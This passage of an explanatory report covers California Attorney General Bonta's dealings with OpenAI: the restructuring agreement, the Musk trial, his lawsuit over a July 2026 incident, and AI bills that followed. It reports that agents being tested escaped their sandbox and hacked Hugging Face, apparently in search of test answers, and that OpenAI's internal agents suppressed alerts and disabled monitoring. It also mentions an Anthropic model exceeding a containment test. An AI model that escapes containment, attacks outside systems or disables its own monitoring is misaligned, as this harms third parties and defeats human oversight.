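Still, the safety committee has used its powers. Kolter testified in 2026 that it had twice formally requested that models be delayed, and that its requests for more data had caused other delays. He also reported no resistance from the company. This is good evidence that control is more than nominal, although the public does not know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why.

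Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, gave less encouraging testimony. He called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization" and said the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". In a September 2026 review, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The group did not say OpenAI had definitely breached any term, but it rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the rule on safety decisions because of the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. A few part-time directors would struggle to check a company of that size without their own staff, so the committee's resources may now matter as much as its formal powers.

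Musk's lead lawyer, Marc Toberoff, objected that the attorneys general "cannot sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct through a hastily arranged deal," according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025). "Hastily" is a poor description of a deal that followed an investigation of about 18 months. The last stage was faster, since OpenAI gave formal notice of the transaction on October 10 and 13, only two weeks before the agreement, but the main change, keeping the nonprofit in control, had been public since May. Toberoff was right that Bonta's promise not to object could not make past conduct lawful. The agreement does not claim to do so, and it says its terms do not determine anyone's rights in other litigation.

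### The 2026 trial and the calls to reopen the agreement

On April 6, 2026, weeks before the trial of Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI asked Bonta and Jennings to investigate Musk. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, accused Musk of "improper and anti-competitive behavior" and of repeatedly trying to seize control of the nonprofit for personal gain, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026). Bonta's office had voiced a similar suspicion about Musk's motives a year earlier. The office does not appear to have announced an investigation.

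The trial could have undone the deal Bonta had accepted. Musk wanted the court to unwind OpenAI's for-profit structure and redirect $150 billion in damages to a charitable trust, according to Fortune (2026). On May 18, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. The judge adopted their advisory verdict and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk promised to appeal, PBS News (2026) reported.

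The verdict left the 2025 agreement in place but was not an endorsement of it. The jurors stopped at the first question on their form and never considered whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Their finding was about when Musk sued, so it does not settle whether Bonta could bring his own claim.

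Bonta's critics cared more about the evidence from the trial than the verdict. On May 6, while the trial was still under way, the EyesOnOpenAI coalition asked him to revisit the agreement before OpenAI went public. The coalition said the evidence suggested that OpenAI's leaders had judged its structure by what they stood to gain, and that OpenAI might have withheld important facts from Bonta. It asked him for an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets and a review of whether the Foundation's governance protected those assets from conflicts of interest (EyesOnOpenAI, 2026).

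Later that month the coalition wrote again, this time about a contract to buy computing equipment from Cerebras Systems. Altman, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and board member Adam D'Angelo were investors in Cerebras. Russell reported in *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties* that the coalition called this "evidence of self-dealing" and wanted Bonta to find out whether OpenAI had withheld details from his office. According to the coalition's report card, OpenAI signed the $20 billion contract about two months after the agreement. These investments are a reason to check how the board approved the contract's terms, though they do not prove that the terms were bad for OpenAI.

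The valuation request is the stronger of the two in the May 6 letter, because the agreement relies on OpenAI's assurance that the nonprofit got a fair deal. If that assurance was wrong, Bonta has grounds to reopen the matter. Correcting the Foundation's share would also be easier before outside investors buy in. OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork for a stock offering in June, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026). The agreement does not list a stock offering among the events that require 21 days' notice. If the offering did not change control, the mission or the Class N rights, OpenAI might not have to notify Bonta.

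Bonta does not appear to have answered either letter publicly or reopened the agreement. When he sued in November 2026, he named the OpenAI Foundation as a defendant alongside the company. But his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance, both of which he could have used against a company that had never been a charity.

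## Why did Bonta sue OpenAI and back limits on AI development?

An incident in July 2026 led to the lawsuit. OpenAI was measuring how well its newest models could hack and had switched off the safeguards that normally stop them from attacking computer systems, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Hundreds of AI agents running on those models left the closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which later concluded that the agents had been looking for the answers to the test.

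OpenAI does not dispute the core of this account. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, which lasted about two and a half days, and shut it down itself. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own tests until days later, and it announced the link on July 21. In an August 26 report, it acknowledged that experimental models had bypassed its controls and compromised Hugging Face's systems and part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The known damage was limited. The agents accessed five customer datasets, but Hugging Face found no effect on its other customer-facing models, datasets or applications.

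Safety advocates worried more about the agents' independence than about the damage. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, told KQED that if a foreign state had done the same, "we would likely call this a dangerous act of cyber-espionage". Ariel Herbert-Voss, OpenAI's first security hire, called this kind of behavior "a really difficult problem to defend against" and gave it as one reason for leaving the company. That comment could help either side in the lawsuit because it suggests that the problem is hard and that people at OpenAI had anticipated it.

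Other states reacted publicly before California did. On August 3, 15 attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records, protect whistleblowers and stop all tests of this kind until it could show it would run them safely. In their letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), they called the tests an "imminent risk of serious harm". All 15 were Republicans, which may explain why Bonta, a Democrat, did not sign. Alabama, one of the 15 states, also subpoenaed the company.

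Bonta announced a formal investigation in early September. He said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a summary of a Politico story. He served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on September 30 and sued less than seven weeks later.

### Why SB 53 did not settle the matter

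California's existing law on the safety of advanced AI, SB 53, did not require OpenAI to report the attack. According to KQED, developers must tell the state about a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone or causes catastrophic harm, and the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Any report would have gone to the state, not the public.

Legislators created the gap when they amended the bill. In a California State Senate press release about an earlier version, Senator Wiener's office listed major cyberattacks and "loss of model control" among the incidents companies would have to report. Legislators later narrowed some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm" and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to California State Assembly committee staff. The earlier wording would probably have covered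 the July attack. Wiener told KQED that the law was still strong but the work was not finished.

SB 53 also requires developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. In February 2026, five months before the attack, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking this rule when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had rated the model "high" for cybersecurity risk, and its framework required extra safeguards to prevent such models from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place.

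OpenAI responded that a model needed these safeguards only if it could also work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test for this ability, as Nolan reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026). Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the safety group Encode, replied that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

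This dispute exposed a weakness in the law, which lets a company write its own rules loosely and explain afterwards what it meant. If a court accepted OpenAI's explanation, the requirement to follow a framework would mean little. Bonta's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would not confirm or deny any investigation. It does not appear to have announced any action on the complaint since. The July attack involved newer models, so it does not prove that the Midas Project was right about GPT-5.3-Codex.

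### The lawsuit of November 16

Bonta filed the case in San Francisco Superior Court against the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the public benefit corporation the Foundation controls. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found that eight other states had sued OpenAI a month earlier, many with claims similar to those against Meta. Their cases concerned harm from ChatGPT, while Bonta's concerns what OpenAI does with models before it releases them.

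His first claim, under the Unfair Competition Law, is mainly about deception. OpenAI had assured customers and the public that it tested models in secure environments and monitored them closely. Bonta alleges that the company knew its safeguards were inadequate, broke its own internal policies, and ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had already escaped. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" in the complaint.

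The second claim is public nuisance. Bonta argues that the tests endanger everyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet, and that the public should not have to pay for protection against a company's experiments. At a press conference, he rejected any suggestion that the agents themselves were to blame, saying "OpenAI is responsible" (Wells, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*, 2026). In his newsletter that week, he wrote that the company had "put growth and speed ahead of safety" (The News International, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026).

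Bonta alleges in the complaint that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 loss-of-control incidents to his investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27, Xinhua reported. If both numbers are right and count the same kind of event, the public knew about roughly a third of the incidents. The total does not show how serious they were. If the complaint is accurate, at least one was grave, because agents gained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems, but others may have been minor.

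Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. He alleges that it answered his subpoenas with "self-serving blog posts", other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. The company did supply the figure of 80, which is some evidence in its favor, but investigators could not work out what went wrong from a total without details. Bonta could have asked a judge to enforce the subpoenas, but suing gave him broader powers to demand documents and question employees under oath, which may be one reason he moved so quickly.

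No court has yet ruled on any of these allegations. Some of the evidence comes from OpenAI itself. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), the company reported in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and a month later it published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. These disclosures support Bonta's claim that OpenAI's controls were weak, but offer less support for his claim that it deceived the public, at least after it published them.

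### What the court could order

Bonta wants a court order to stop the alleged unlawful practices and fix the nuisance. He also wants OpenAI to return money it obtained improperly, give up profits from the violations and pay $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a judge counted each of 80 incidents once against both defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000. They would be far larger if the judge counted every customer OpenAI misled. Even so, an order that changed how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the money.

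Such an order might require outside checks on test environments, or human monitoring. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) cites testimony to Congress from groups such as the nonprofit evaluator METR that many AI companies rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. If OpenAI does the same, the case could set a standard for other companies too.

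The deception claim looks stronger than the public nuisance claim, because a judge can compare OpenAI's public assurances with its internal records. Public nuisance is harder to prove because the attack's main known victim was a single company, and Bonta has to show that the continuing danger interferes with a right the whole community shares. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* had already reported lawyers' doubts about suing over AI risks before a disaster. Bonta is in a better position than someone suing over a hypothetical catastrophe, because an attack has happened, but a judge could still find the danger to everyone else too speculative.

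Bonta based the suit on consumer law rather than the 2025 agreement, which the introduction to the complaint does not mention. He probably did so because consumer law lets him focus on what OpenAI promised and what it did, whereas under the agreement he would have had to prove how directors and the safety committee made particular decisions. He can still enforce the agreement later, and evidence from this case could help. He also named the Foundation as a defendant, so any order can bind the body responsible for overseeing safety.

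### Was OpenAI singled out?

OpenAI replied that Bonta seemed to be singling it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that since July the company had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for disclosing further incidents. In the fuller statement in Smalley (2026), *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents, alleging deception*, OpenAI also said it had notified the affected organizations.

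There is good evidence that the problem extends beyond OpenAI. In April, an Anthropic researcher challenged an early version of the company's Mythos model to leave an isolated system, and the model went further than asked, KQED reported. On November 12, four days before Bonta sued, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and the former xAI under the same consumer law. Their filing, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), alleges that an Anthropic model sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and that another incident involved Georgia's vote-count data.

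Bonta named Anthropic alongside OpenAI in his remarks of September 30, but he does not appear to have announced a formal investigation of Anthropic or a lawsuit against it. A confidential inquiry is possible, since his office does not usually confirm such inquiries.

OpenAI is therefore right that Bonta has treated it differently, but that does not make the treatment unfair. Hundreds of its agents attacked another company for days without OpenAI noticing, and Bonta says OpenAI then withheld information from him. If OpenAI misled people about its safeguards, the fact that other companies have the same problem is no defense. OpenAI's complaint will be stronger if Bonta learns that another company did something comparable and does not act.

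The suit could also discourage openness. When KQED reported on the July attack, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers that had publicly disclosed failures to contain their models. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had disclosed none, though they may have had some. A company watching this case might decide it is safer to publish less, unless the law forces every developer to report.

### The Keeping Human Control of AI Act

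In early December 2026, Bonta and Senator Josh Becker, a Democrat from the San Francisco Peninsula, introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which would require safety reports from the five AI labs that are advancing fastest. Bonta is sponsoring the bill with Encode and the Secure AI Project, two safety groups that also sponsored SB 53. In *Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers*, Becker described the bill as a way to ensure that safety "keeps pace with innovation", and CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* referred to "speed limits".

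The bill targets recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable successors. Bonta had raised this subject in his complaint against OpenAI, where he quoted a warning from current and former employees that rapid progress could lead to an "irreversible loss of control in the very near term". The lawsuit can at most change how one company tests its models, while Bonta is trying to use the bill to slow the process that makes those models harder to control.

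It has four main parts:

- Each lab would send the state a safety report every month, and independent outsiders would verify it.
- A cap would limit the share of its computing power that a lab could devote to recursive self-improvement.
- A lab would have to wait before using a new model to train others.
- The Office of Emergency Services would review the caps every quarter and adjust them.

The monthly reports most directly address the Hugging Face case. Bonta learned of the 80 incidents only because he investigated, and he still lacks the details. Under the bill, the state would receive information regularly and would not have to rely on a company's word.

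The cap is more ambitious and harder to get right. It limits the share of a lab's computing power that can go to self-improvement, according to The San Francisco Focal's *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), so a lab that doubled its total computing power could also double the amount it used for self-improvement. The state would then have to halve the cap to hold that amount steady. The quarterly reviews make that possible, but the Office of Emergency Services mainly deals with disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes and would need specialists to do it well. Labs might also relabel self-improvement work as ordinary research or software development, so much would depend on the definitions and on how much access the outside verifiers got.

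A second proposal in the same package would go further by imposing a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026), which also reported plans for safety standards and emergency shutdowns. Bonta is sponsoring Becker's bill, which would let labs continue work on self-improving AI within limits. The San Francisco Focal's *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026) described him more broadly as backing two Bay Area senators' effort to slow self-improvement, but that is weaker evidence that he supports a complete halt.

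Both bills are separate from the federal Human Control Over AI Act, despite the similar name. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, announced that plan in September. It would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist and would add criminal penalties, as Stan reported in *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (2026).

Some lawmakers had first hoped that companies would slow down voluntarily. After the Hugging Face attack, Senator Scott Wiener and the legislators who wrote AI safety laws in New York and Illinois called on leading companies to agree on a pace for development and let independent experts verify it, according to Wiener's *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*. Becker's bill would make a version of that pact compulsory for five companies. A company might refuse a voluntary pact because it fears that its rivals would continue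 at full speed. The bill would remove that fear only for the rivals it covers, and a lab in China could ignore it.

Responding to the lawsuit, OpenAI said it wanted "strong, practical safety standards for the entire industry". That statement does not endorse Becker's bill, and the leading companies do not appear to have taken detailed public positions on the bill in its first days. They will have time to lobby. A bill enacted in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028, unless two-thirds of legislators pass it as an urgent measure.

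### Bonta's stand on federal preemption

Congress could override such a law before California could enforce it. Bonta has opposed federal preemption of state AI laws since at least May 2025, when he joined 40 attorneys general from both parties in a letter to Congress. "I strongly oppose any effort to block states" from regulating AI sensibly, he said then, according to California Insider's *California AG Urges Senate Not to Override State AI Regulations*. He mainly argues that AI changes quickly and states can respond faster than Congress.

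That November, Bonta joined a coalition against preemption in the defense bill. The coalition argued that states need to use their existing laws and write new ones, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Bonta Sounds Alarm* (2025). In a separate letter, he emphasized that California is the birthplace of AI and the world's fourth-largest economy. He said the state was "better suited" than anyone else to create a safe environment for innovation, in a statement quoted in The Center Square's *Bonta opposes language stripping states of control over AI*.

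Supporters of preemption usually argue that companies should not have to follow dozens of different state laws, especially while the United States is competing with China. Both sides can cite the Hugging Face incident. States demanded answers from OpenAI within weeks, as Bonta would have predicted, but they acted separately and made different demands, and California's own AI safety law did not require a report.

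Becker's bill strengthens the argument for a national rule, because its cap on computing power would affect how companies develop models that people use everywhere. Labs might also move the work to data centers outside California and argue that the state has no authority over it. A federal law on AI development would be much more likely to preempt the cap than Bonta's lawsuit, which relies on laws against deception and nuisance that apply to every business.
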